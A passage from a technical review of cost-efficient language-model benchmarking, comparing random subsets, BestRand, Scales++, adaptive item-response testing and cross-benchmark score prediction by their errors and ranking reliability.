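A new family of models caused much less trouble. In each of five runs, Bowyer and colleagues removed a different family from the sources and used its models as targets. The mRMR method's error stayed at 1.5 points and its tau at 0.80. This suggests that higher ability, rather than an unfamiliar developer, breaks the regression. However, the family labels, such as meta-llama and ibm-granite, resemble account names on Hugging Face, so other people's modified versions of Llama may have stayed among the sources, which would make the test a little easier.

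Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. They intend the subsets for developers who test checkpoints or compare variants of a model far from the frontier. This use is sensible, but their right-or-wrong tests used finished models from leaderboards, whose scores differ much more than those of neighbouring checkpoints. Their method also needs enough source models. With only 15, the tinyBenchmarks estimator had smaller errors.

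AIPW reduced the error on similar models by 15% compared with the random average but left tau unchanged. Correcting for an easy or hard subset moves all the targets' scores together, so a developer who only wants a ranking may gain little from AIPW.

### Why random subsets occasionally fail

Ling and colleagues focus on this common shift, which they measure as the average error over all models. The mean absolute error can never be smaller than the size of the shift. If all models have the same standard error SE on a subset, and their scores on individual questions have an average correlation of ρ, then for M models

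typical size of the common shift = SE × √[ ρ + (1 − ρ)/M ]

As M grows, only the second term vanishes. Testing more models cannot average the shift away, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Ling and colleagues attribute this to shared designs, overlapping training data and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output.

With 100 random questions, many models at about 72% accuracy, and a correlation of 0.3 between models, each model's standard error is 4.5 points and the typical common shift is 4.5 × √0.3, or 2.5 points. Even a subset with no common shift would have a mean absolute error of 3.0 points, because each model's score also varies independently. A small shift adds little, since it makes some models' errors larger and others' smaller. Half the subsets would have a mean absolute error between 3.0 and 3.3 points. A large shift moves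 nearly every score in the same direction, and about 6% of subsets would have a mean absolute error above 5 points.

This explains why random sampling usually does well but sometimes does badly. It also supports the warning from Maia Polo and colleagues that random sampling "can result in a large estimation error". The theory assumes that every pair of models has the same correlation, which is only roughly true, but its predicted error distributions closely match the ones Ling and colleagues measured.

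### Keeping the best of many random subsets

Their method, BestRand, tries to avoid the bad draws with the help of a few cheap models, which they call probes. To choose 100 questions with the default settings, an evaluator would:

1. Draw 400 questions at random and run five probe models on them.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the 400 questions.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of 100 questions from the 400, and calculate the probes' averages on each one.
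4. Keep the subset whose five averages are closest to those on all 400 questions, and run the target models on it.

The target's score is the plain average of its answers. BestRand uses the probes only to reject unusually easy or hard subsets, so unlike regression, it does not pull strong models' scores towards old ones.

The pool of 400 questions may itself be too easy or too hard. Its common shift is typically half as large as that of 100 random questions, and selecting questions from the pool cannot remove it. On a large benchmark, the search can therefore reduce the typical shift by at most half.

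Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 44 text benchmarks, 16 benchmarks with images and 10 agent benchmarks. The table gives the mean absolute errors with 10% of the questions.

| Method | Text | Images and text | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 2.67 | 2.61 | 4.82 |
| Random average | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| tinyBenchmarks estimator | 3.26 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| Anchor average | 6.78 | 6.66 | 7.84 |

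BestRand had the lowest average error in nearly every comparison, with subsets of 2% to 50% of a benchmark. It also roughly halved the risk of a large error compared with random sampling, tinyBenchmarks and a newer clustering method called ZipBench.

BestRand improves modestly on random sampling. By the sampling formula, a random subset would need about 13.5% of the questions to match BestRand's 10% on text benchmarks, so BestRand saves about 3.5% of a full run for each target. Running five probes on 40% of the benchmark takes as many answers as two full runs, so if the probes cost as much as the targets, the method breaks even only after about 57 targets. It breaks even much sooner if the probes cost a tenth as much or if published answers are used.

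BestRand also kept its advantage on stronger models. When low-scoring models were the probes and high-scoring ones the targets, its error was 1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for random sampling and 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks. With older probes and newer targets, the errors were 1.73, 2.01 and 2.27. Ling and colleagues report an overall error reduction of 21.8% across their tests of unfamiliar models, but that figure is an average over comparisons with several other methods, and the reduction against random sampling alone was 13%.

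### Choosing questions by what they demand

The methods for choosing questions described so far all need answers from other models. *Scales++* (2025) uses only the text of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. The method then compresses the 16 ratings to three numbers, groups similar questions and picks one from each group. As with anchor points, each chosen question counts in proportion to the size of its group.

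A second estimate comes from the target's own answers. For each scale, the software fits a curve that relates the target's success to the question's rating. It then averages the curves to predict the target's answers to all the other questions. The final score is a weighted mix of the two estimates.

The main test used the combined score on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. The targets were the 95 newest of the 395 models from the tinyBenchmarks data, and the other 300 supplied the data for the tinyBenchmarks estimator.

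| Questions | Random average | tinyBenchmarks estimator | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

With 71 questions, the rated subset was a point more accurate than the random average. With 143 or more questions, the difference was within the margin of error. A cheaper version, in which a small network predicts the ratings, gave similar results. On the six separate benchmarks, the best method varied from case to case.

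The approach makes most sense for a new benchmark that few models have been tested on. *Scales++* tries it on one such benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, by predicting the scores of six recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, the error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, it was 2.9 compared with 3.2, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the results. The released subsets are the ones that best predicted these six models' scores, so they may do somewhat worse on other models.

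### Where the studies disagree

The studies reach quite different conclusions about tinyBenchmarks. The table compares its estimator with the random average in each study's main test. The studies average their errors over different benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

| Study | Source models | Questions | Random average | tinyBenchmarks estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
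| Zhang and colleagues | 62 to 336 | 50 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Bowyer and colleagues | 30 | 10% of each benchmark | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Ling and colleagues, text | 5 | 10% of each benchmark | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| *Scales++* | 300 | 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| *Scales++* | 300 | 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The number of source models probably explains the result from Ling and colleagues. Five models provide only five right or wrong answers per question, far too few to estimate how difficult the question is and how well it separates models. When they used hundreds or thousands of source models, the methods that learn from past results improved, and the best of them became comparable to BestRand. Their main table is therefore good evidence about what to do with little data, but not a fair test of tinyBenchmarks as its designers intended it to be used.

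The same explanation does not work for *Scales++*, which had 300 source models. In that paper, the error of the part of the estimator based purely on item response theory rose from 6.2 points with 71 questions to 8.1 with 573, although an estimate should not get worse as the target answers more questions. In Zhang and colleagues' test on similar models, the error of the same part fell from 3.5 points with 50 questions to 1.3 with 200. The difference may come from fitting one formula to six benchmarks at once or from a poor fit, but the published results are not enough to tell.

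Anchor points did worse in these studies than in Vivek and colleagues' tests. The average score on anchor points usually had a larger error than the average on a random subset, and in Bowyer and colleagues' tests it also ranked models less accurately. Larger subsets probably explain part of the difference, since Vivek and colleagues found that the advantage of anchor points shrank as subsets grew.

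The anchor average's error on stronger models also differs between studies, from 5.6 points in Zhang and colleagues' test to 9.0 in Bowyer and colleagues'. A likely cause is the number of weak source models. If all the sources fail the same 30% of a benchmark, those questions look identical and form one group. A single anchor point represents that group, so the target's answer to it changes the estimate by 30 points. Such groups are larger with only 30 weak sources than with 200.

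The studies agree more closely about models that are better than all the source models. Ridge regression on a fixed subset fails badly, and the tinyBenchmarks estimator is no better than the average score on a random subset. Only AIPW and BestRand improve on that average, by about 7% to 14%. However, most of this evidence comes from splitting older leaderboard models by score. The test on Humanity's Last Exam used recent leading models, but only six, and it did not include regression, AIPW or BestRand.

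## Which pairs of models a small subset can order

Studies of subsets mostly report an average error, or a Kendall's tau for a whole pool of models, but a developer usually wants to compare two particular models, often with similar scores. A subset can misorder most pairs of models with similar scores and still have a high tau.

### Why a high tau can mislead

Suppose four companies each release two versions of a model that score half a point apart on the full benchmark, and models from different companies score at least 3 points apart. A subset that ranks the companies correctly but reverses each company's two versions gets 4 of the 28 pairs wrong, for a tau of 0.71.

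With 20 such companies, the subset still reverses each company's two versions, but these are only 20 of 780 pairs, so tau rises to 0.95. The increase comes entirely from the easy comparisons that the larger pool adds, since the subset is no better at close ones.

*STRABLE* (2026), a paper on machine learning for tables, derives a general version of this. As two independent benchmarks grow, the expected tau between their rankings approaches 1 faster when the models are further apart. So two benchmarks with a tau of 0.9 over hundreds of varied models may agree much less on ten similar ones.

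Researchers still usually judge rankings by overall correlation, as Bowyer and colleagues did in their tests. Ling and colleagues moved their correlations to an appendix because all the leading methods scored well on them, which is also a reason to look for a more sensitive measure.

### The smallest gap a subset can detect

Yauney and colleagues provide one by sorting pairs of models by how far apart they are:

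1. Calculate the gap between each pair of target models on the full benchmark, and sort the pairs into bins half a point wide.
2. In each bin, find the share of pairs in which the better model also leads on the subset.
3. Report the smallest gap at which this share reaches 80%.

They call the result the Minimum Detectable Ability Difference. If it is 5 points for a subset, that subset cannot reliably order models less than 5 points apart. The idea comes from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which found that several test sets in GLUE were too small for most comparisons with the best models of the time. The new measure treats the full benchmark's order as correct, which a significance test does not.

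Yauney and colleagues used stored answers from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The second version supplied 470 models, of which 409 to 447 had complete results, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (47 subjects) | 10,631 | 366 | 27–76% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 447 | 10–59% |
| BIG-bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | 409 | 25–75% |
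| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 448 | 420 | 21–45% |

In each of 50 trials, they split the benchmark in half and drew up to 300 source models and 50 targets at random. They picked 10 to 1,000 questions from one half (at most 200 for GPQA). In the main results, this half also serves as the full benchmark, so the "full" MMLU-Pro score covers about 6,000 questions.

They compared four selection methods: Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks, sampling from groups of questions on which source models had similar confidence, and a method that picks questions as unlike each other as possible. They also tested two kinds of random sampling, one from the whole benchmark and one with an equal number of questions from each subject.

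### From 10 questions to 500

For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method gave the right order more than 65% of the time with 10 questions. With 500 questions, several methods, including random sampling, gave the right order more than 90% of the time.

With 10 questions, the smallest gap between two models that any method could reliably detect was 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro and about 6 on the other two benchmarks. Anchor Points did best at this size, though its MMLU-Pro figure is uncertain because a poster by Yauney and colleagues gives 5 points. The other methods did much worse. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20.

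Ties account for part of random sampling's poor result. A score on 10 questions has only 11 possible values, so two models often tie, and the definition requires the better model to lead outright. If 35% of the questions are ones that exactly one of the two models gets right, the formula for paired gaps gives a detectable gap of about 15 points when half the ties count as correct. Counting every tie as a failure raises the gap to about 20 points, the value Yauney and colleagues measured. Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks weight their questions unequally, which makes ties rarer.

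The differences between methods shrink quickly as subsets grow. The table gives the smallest detectable gap on MMLU-Pro, in points. The figures for 50 and 100 questions come from a longer run of 100 trials and have margins of error of 0.6 to 1.2 points.

| Questions | Random sampling | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 2 or less | 2 or less | 2 or less |

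A random subset of 100 questions does almost as well as 50 anchor points and doesn't require any source models. Yauney and colleagues conclude that random sampling is competitive from about 250 questions on the three larger benchmarks. With 500 questions on MMLU, random sampling and tinyBenchmarks both had a detectable gap of 2 points. For GPQA, Yauney and colleagues find random sampling competitive from 200 questions, but this means little because each half of GPQA has only 224.

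Anchor Points improves little as the subset grows, and at 1,000 questions it needed a larger gap between two models to order them than any other method did. Yauney and colleagues suspect this is because each anchor point represents a group of questions, and the groups vary widely in size. Of 1,000 anchor points on MMLU-Pro, 47% represented only themselves, while the largest tenth of the groups contained half the benchmark. A few heavily weighted answers can therefore change the score substantially. Adding source models helped much less than adding questions.

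BenTo, a method that keeps whole subjects, reduces MMLU to three subjects with 801 questions. The detectable gap for this subset was 1.5 points, which is the same as for 801 random questions and better than the HELM studies would suggest. This is only one carefully chosen set, so the result does not show that any three subjects would work as well.

In these tests, tau also depended on how widely the models' scores were spread. With 10 anchor points, tau was 0.73 on BIG-bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, although the detectable gap was about 6 points on both. GPQA scores cover a range half as wide, so more pairs of models have close scores. Tau is still useful for comparing methods on the same models, and across all the experiments it tended to be higher when the detectable gap was smaller (a rank correlation of −0.79).

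### Models of the same size

Developers often compare models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. With 10 or 25 questions, no method could reliably detect a gap smaller than 5 points, so Yauney and colleagues conclude that subsets this small are unlikely to order those pairs the way the full benchmark does.

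"Unlikely" here means a chance below 80%, so the subset would still order many of these pairs correctly. For two models 2.5 points apart, 25 random questions would give the right order about 59% of the time. This assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of the questions, and it counts half the ties as correct. At that rate, the subset would reverse about two fifths of the close pairs, or a fifth of all pairs. With 1,000 questions, the detectable gap for most methods fell to 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were still closer than that.

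The best 8-billion-parameter model was easier to place than the others because about two thirds of its comparisons involved gaps of more than 5 points, against one third for a model in the middle. A small subset can therefore often identify the best model when it is well ahead, but that model is no easier to place when the top scores are close.

A small subset can order models of different sizes much more reliably than models of similar size. If the subset can only detect gaps of at least 5 points, about a third of the pairs of models with 6 to 8 billion parameters are too close to order reliably, as are 36% of the pairs with 68 to 72 billion. Only 7% of the pairs with one model from each group are too close, but few developers need a test to know that the larger model is better.

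### Held-out questions

A subset chosen to match one set of questions might suit those questions too closely. To check, Yauney and colleagues compared each subset's rankings with those on the unused half of the benchmark. For subsets drawn from a whole benchmark, the detectable gap grew by at most half a point on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-bench Hard, and by more on GPQA.

The increase was larger when they built a separate subset for each subject. On MMLU-Pro it averaged 1.07 points for tinyBenchmarks, 0.37 for Anchor Points and 1.18 for random sampling. Random sampling doesn't use the source models' answers, so it can't overfit to them, and overfitting is probably not the main cause. Half a subject has only about 430 questions on average, and two samples of that size will often rank models with similar scores differently.

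### How many questions to use

Yauney and colleagues consider 10 well-chosen questions enough for a rough idea of a new model's level. About 100 random questions are a safer choice for most teams, since they require no source models and cost little more. That many will usually rank two models correctly if their scores are 5 points apart.

Neighbouring checkpoints often score within a point of each other. If two checkpoints are 1 point apart, and on 15% of the questions exactly one of them is right, a random subset needs about 1,060 questions to order them correctly 80% of the time.

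*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that a team's best checkpoints on a 36-question test scored 7 to 11 points lower when retested on 500 samples. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky checkpoints. If five checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, the highest score on 36 questions would be almost 10 points too high on average. Even so, the version that the small test ranked first remained the best of its family.

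Even a full run leaves some uncertainty, because scores move up and down between checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the science test ARC Challenge varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. HellaSwag scores were steadier, but different models' scores were also closer together.

Changing the scoring rule can help more than adding questions. Heineman and colleagues used an existing collection of models trained on 25 different datasets to check whether small models predicted the order of larger ones. When they scored HellaSwag by accuracy, models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of 74.3% of the pairs correctly. When they scored it by the log-probability of the right ending, divided by its length in bytes, the share rose to 95.3%. These shares equal (1 + tau)/2, so tau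 rose from 0.49 to 0.91. Each comparison used the same rule for the small and larger models, so the result does not show that the two rules rank models alike.

They also found that 16 selected MMLU subjects predicted the larger models' order 2.6 percentage points better than all of MMLU did. Such a subset serves a different purpose from one meant to reproduce the full score. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the same kind of analysis but moved from subsets of 1,000 questions to full benchmarks where these were available.

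Supporting a claim that a model leads a leaderboard requires the full benchmark, and even that may be too small. In the 40 comparisons that Kotawala tested, every gap above 5 points met the standard for a reliable difference, but 4 of the 10 gaps between 2 and 5 points did not. Two neighbours in the MMLU-Pro top ten were 0.08 points apart, or about 10 questions out of 12,032. Leaderboards also add models continually, which makes it more likely that some chance difference will be mistaken for a real one. A statistical test that allows for repeated checking needs about 2.15 times as many questions.

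### Models near the ceiling

No model in Yauney and colleagues' tests scored above 76% on any of the four benchmarks, which did not include HellaSwag. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models now exceed 90% on MMLU, while newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score.

The formula for paired gaps still works for random subsets at that level. If exactly one of two models is right on 8% of the questions, 250 random questions can reliably order the models when their scores are about 1.5 points apart. That gap is slightly smaller than the one subsets could resolve in the tests, but leading models are often even closer.

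It is unknown how well the selection methods would work when models score near the maximum. They might do better than random sampling by skipping questions that every strong model answers correctly. But on MMLU, the questions that still divide strong models probably include many with faulty answer keys, so a subset that concentrated on them would measure agreement with the key, including its errors. Testing this would require many leading models' answers to individual questions, which developers rarely publish.

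## Choosing questions during the test, and predicting scores from other benchmarks

The subsets in the earlier sections give every target model the same questions, many of which are far too easy or far too hard for any one model. Adaptive testing, a method from education, chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. Cross-benchmark prediction skips whole benchmarks and estimates the model's scores on them from its existing results on others.

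### Matching each question to the model

An adaptive test needs a question bank, which is a benchmark whose questions already have difficulty values. Researchers get these values by fitting item response theory to source models' answers. The software then runs a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the target model's ability.
2. Calculate how much each unused question would reveal about a model of that ability, and ask the most informative one.
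3. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far. A right answer raises the estimate, so the next question is usually harder.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set length or the estimate is precise enough.

Step 2 uses Fisher information, which measures how much one answer would sharpen the ability estimate. It is the same quantity, a² × P × (1 − P), that metabench used to pick its fixed subset. Difficulty b is now on the same scale as ability t, so a model with t = b has an even chance of a right answer:

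P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

A model with ability t = 1 could be given either of two questions that separate models equally sharply, with a = 1.5. The easy one has b = −2, so P, the chance of a right answer, is 0.99 and the information is 0.024. The other matches the model's ability, with b = 1, so P is 0.5 and the information is 0.56, 23 times as much. A right answer to the easy question is almost certain in advance, so it hardly changes the ability estimate. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The standard error is 0.30 after twenty matched questions and 1.43 after twenty easy ones.

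### Fluid Benchmarking during training

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this loop to training checkpoints, which vary a great deal in ability. They fitted the question values to 102 base models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, leaving out relatives of the models they planned to test. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters.

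The table compares three methods with 100 questions each: plain accuracy on random questions, an ability estimate from random questions, and the adaptive test. Rank distance is the average gap between a checkpoint's rank on the benchmark and its rank on a related one (ARC Challenge for MMLU and WinoGrande for HellaSwag). Fluctuation is the total distance the score moves between checkpoints, divided by the score's net change over training, so a steadily rising curve has a fluctuation of about 1. The last measure is the rank correlation between score and training time.

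| Benchmark and measure | Random, accuracy | Random, ability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, rank distance | 20.5 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| MMLU, fluctuation | 49.7 | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| MMLU, correlation with training time | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| HellaSwag, rank distance | 12.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| HellaSwag, fluctuation | 3.8 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag, correlation with training time | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

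Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from estimating ability instead of accuracy. Adaptive selection matters more for reducing fluctuation, especially on HellaSwag, where the ability estimate from random questions fluctuated three times as much as plain accuracy.

The paper's headline result is that adaptive testing beats random sampling on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions. This must mean 10 questions against 500, since the subsets ranged from 10 to 500. Averaged over all six benchmarks, however, 10 adaptive questions did slightly worse than 500 random ones on all three measures.

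Hofmann and colleagues also made a comparison missing from Madaan and colleagues' criticism of item response theory. With 100 questions per benchmark, average fluctuation was 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks, 19.8 for accuracy on randomly chosen questions and 6.1 for the adaptive test. The fixed tinyBenchmarks subsets therefore seem to add noise beyond what their small size explains, but the adaptive test's result shows that item response theory does not have to be noisy.

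None of these measures shows whether an adaptive test reproduces the full benchmark's scores or ranking. Fifty adaptive questions even did better on all three measures than accuracy on the full benchmark did. The full benchmark's fluctuation was 23.8, more than twice that of 500 random questions, although a full run should fluctuate less than a sample. A few curves with almost no net change probably inflate the average fluctuation.

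The evidence supports only a narrow version of the claim that adaptive testing delays saturation. In the last 30% of OLMo 2 7B's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no clear upward trend, while the adaptive estimate kept rising. Over the whole run, the correlation with training time was 0.91 for random accuracy and 0.99 for the adaptive test. Noise could explain much of the difference, since a score near 80% on 500 random questions has a standard error of almost 2 points. Consistent with this, Madaan and colleagues found a nearly uninterrupted rise on the full HellaSwag for models of similar size. The experiment did not include any of the leading models that score about 95%, so it does not show that adaptive testing can separate them.

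### Stopping once the order is clear

An adaptive test can also vary in length. In one HellaSwag experiment, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The test needed about 20 questions for OLMo 1 7B early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, test several models at once and stop when the order of every neighbouring pair is clear. For models A and B,

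probability that A is better = Φ[ (t_A − t_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²) ]

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. Suppose the estimated abilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If both standard errors are 0.3, the probability is 92%, short of the 97.5% that the rule requires, so testing continues. Once both standard errors fall to 0.2, the probability is 98% and the pair is settled. Until then, each new question goes to the model whose testing should reduce the uncertainty most per dollar, which is often the cheaper one. Pairs that are still unclear when the budget runs out count as ties.

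The experiments used summaries, translations and other written answers with graded scores, so they are only indirect evidence about MMLU and HellaSwag. In each trial, four of 21 models were targets and the other 17 were sources. With about 22 questions per target, or 2% of a full run, Kendall's tau averaged 0.75. It was 0.62 with random questions at the same cost and 0.71 with a fixed subset. Early stopping used 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than an adaptive test of equal length for every model, and tau fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

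The paper also reports 99% accuracy, but only for pairs with a confident order. The method left 51% of pairs undecided as ties, compared with 26% on the full data. The savings also exclude the work of running the source models on every question, which takes about 70 later evaluations to offset. For MMLU and HellaSwag, public results already provide those runs.

### Different questions for each model

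Adaptive testing can give two models different questions, so it loses some of the precision that comes from comparing them on the same ones. Its more informative questions have to make up for this loss, which should be small for models of similar ability. In Fluid Benchmarking, every model gets the same first question and later questions depend on its estimated ability, so similar models will often get the same questions.

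Old source models are a more serious problem. Questions that no source model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, even if some are harder than others. A target model stronger than all the sources soon reaches these questions, and the test can then no longer measure its ability precisely. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly refitting the question values with results from newer models.

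Models from an unfamiliar developer cause less trouble. Balkır and colleagues calibrated their questions on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Alibaba and Amazon. Tau averaged 0.76 for the adaptive test, 0.63 for a fixed subset and 0.58 for random questions. On both versions of a TruthfulQA test, the fixed subset put the three models in nearly reverse order. Each ranking has only three pairs of models, so the averages are rough.

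Adaptive selection also seems to avoid questions with wrong answer keys. Adaptive tests of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of about 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in random samples of the same size. Mislabelled questions tend to separate models poorly, so they have low discrimination (*a*) and provide little information.

### Filling in a table of scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells in this table, or 23.3%, contain a score. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the others from an assumption that a few underlying factors explain most differences between models. Each prediction is a sum:

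predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The two u values describe the model and the two v values describe the benchmark. The program first converts each percentage s to log[s/(100 − s)], which stretches the scale near its ends. A rise from 90% to 93% then counts about as much as one from 50% to 60%. Next, the program puts all benchmarks on a common scale and finds the u and v values that best fit the known scores. In the completed table, the main factor is general ability. The second factor separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research by agents.

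Predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors, which is good evidence for the assumption. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table without gaps. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors would perfectly explain the scores of any six models.

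With half of each model's scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points. Knowing the scores on five selected benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, reduced the median error to 3.9 points. This figure somewhat understates the error because it includes the five known scores as predictions with zero error, and because Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected the five benchmarks using the same table of scores on which they measured the error.

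They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score per model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians again count each known score as an error of zero, which lowers them. For example, if ten of a model's 30 scores are known, only about a quarter of the 20 real predictions have errors smaller than the median over all 30.

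BenchPress ranked two models on the same benchmark correctly in 83.8% of pairs, and in 92.1% of pairs whose scores differed by at least 5 points. The published counts imply that it ranked only about 56% of closer pairs correctly, so predictions of this kind are nearly useless for comparing neighbouring checkpoints. The 56% is a rough figure because the published percentages are medians over benchmarks.

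### When to distrust a prediction

BenchPress made larger errors on benchmarks with widely spread scores, few results or no close correlation with another benchmark. It also did worse on models with few known scores or no similar model in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos combine these factors with how much several prediction methods disagree to estimate the risk of a large error. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk and 3.1 points for the 60% with the lowest. A team could accept the lowest-risk predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

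Even a low-risk prediction can hide an unexpected strength or failure, because it assumes that the model follows the usual pattern. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability to six benchmarks together, Amber 6.7B's estimated ability rose during training even though it got worse on TruthfulQA, because the other benchmarks mostly determined the estimate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails or whether it may have seen the test questions. Teams should therefore be reluctant to skip a benchmark when they have changed something that could affect the skill it tests.

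### Sixteen questions for 112 tasks

A developer can also combine the two designs, choosing questions adaptively from some benchmarks to predict scores on others. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 language models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their statistical model describes each language model by one general ability and a few more specialised ones. After a target model had answered 16 questions, its predicted scores on 112 other tasks had a mean absolute error of just under 7 points. After 128 questions, the error was just under 6 points.

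The target model had answered no questions from those 112 tasks, but the source models had answered all of them, so the result does not show that 16 questions can predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken yet. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the tasks' true scores, because each was an average over only 128 questions. For a model with 70% accuracy, this variation can add an error of about 3 points.

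Krumdick and colleagues also considered the cost of each question. For GPT-4o, one type of table puzzle costs 60 times as much as an MMLU question about world religions. When they chose questions by information per expected token, the total needed to reach a 7-point error fell from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest questions worked much worse. At $10 per million tokens, the reduction saves little more than a dollar per model, so it matters mainly to teams that test many checkpoints.

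The main analysis excluded reasoning models, whose answers use far more tokens. In a small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks, accuracy did not fall significantly when the model reasoned.

### Models that have answered different questions

Some methods use the text of stored answers instead of marks. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) converts each answer to a list of numbers that reflects its content, places models that give similar answers close together, and predicts a target model's score from the scores of the models near it. On MedQA, a medical exam, the method's error with a single question was 11.7 points, compared with 42.9 for the plain score on that question, but guessing the average score of the other models gave an error of 13.1 points without asking any questions. With 64 questions, the method was slightly more accurate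 than the plain score on MedQA (an error of 3.9 points against 4.3) but clearly less accurate on mathematics (7.0 against 3.9).

This method works only if the models have answered the same questions. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, removed that requirement by comparing every answer from one model with every answer from another:

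similarity of two models = sum of (question similarity × answer similarity) / sum of question similarities

Answers to two different algebra problems now count towards the comparison, while an algebra answer and a translation count for much less.

They tested the method on 18 tasks from HELM Lite, using 93 models that each answered different random questions. With one question per task, the method's error was 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the plain score. With eight questions, the plain score was more accurate (9.2 points against 10.9), but a weighted mix of the two had an error of 7.3. For tasks that a model had not attempted, the method was about as accurate as BenchPress's approach when results for all 93 models were available (10.4 points against 10.5), and more accurate when results for only ten were available (12.0 against 13.9).

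These errors are too large for close comparisons. The test was also simpler than real use, because Helm and colleagues deleted results at random, whereas in practice which results are missing depends on who made a model and how well people expect it to do. The tasks did not include MMLU or HellaSwag. The gains were largest on tasks with richer written answers, so the method may help less when a model's only output is a letter from A to D.

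### Sharing results that others can trust

All of these methods depend on results from earlier models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the EvalEval Coalition's shared format for such results and its public collection of them. Each record lists the model, the scoring rule and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. It can also include the settings and a separate file with the prompt, answer and score for every question. Converters translate output from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect into the shared format. By May 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

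The collection keeps conflicting results, such as LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores, and its records let users trace the difference to the evaluation programs used. Without that information, a prediction method could treat a difference between programs as a difference between models.

Automatic checks ensure that a record follows the format, but not that its score is correct, and contributors may leave out settings they do not know. Selective or generous reporting by developers can therefore still distort predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' own scores may be too high, but their paper is inconsistent about how many scores in their table come from developers. According to one passage, about four fifths do, but according to another, roughly half of the scores come from outside sources.

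Results for individual questions are much scarcer than overall scores. In the same collection, Helm and colleagues found them for only 165 models and 36 benchmarks, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. Adaptive testing is therefore easiest to set up for older benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag, where answers from thousands of models are publicly available.
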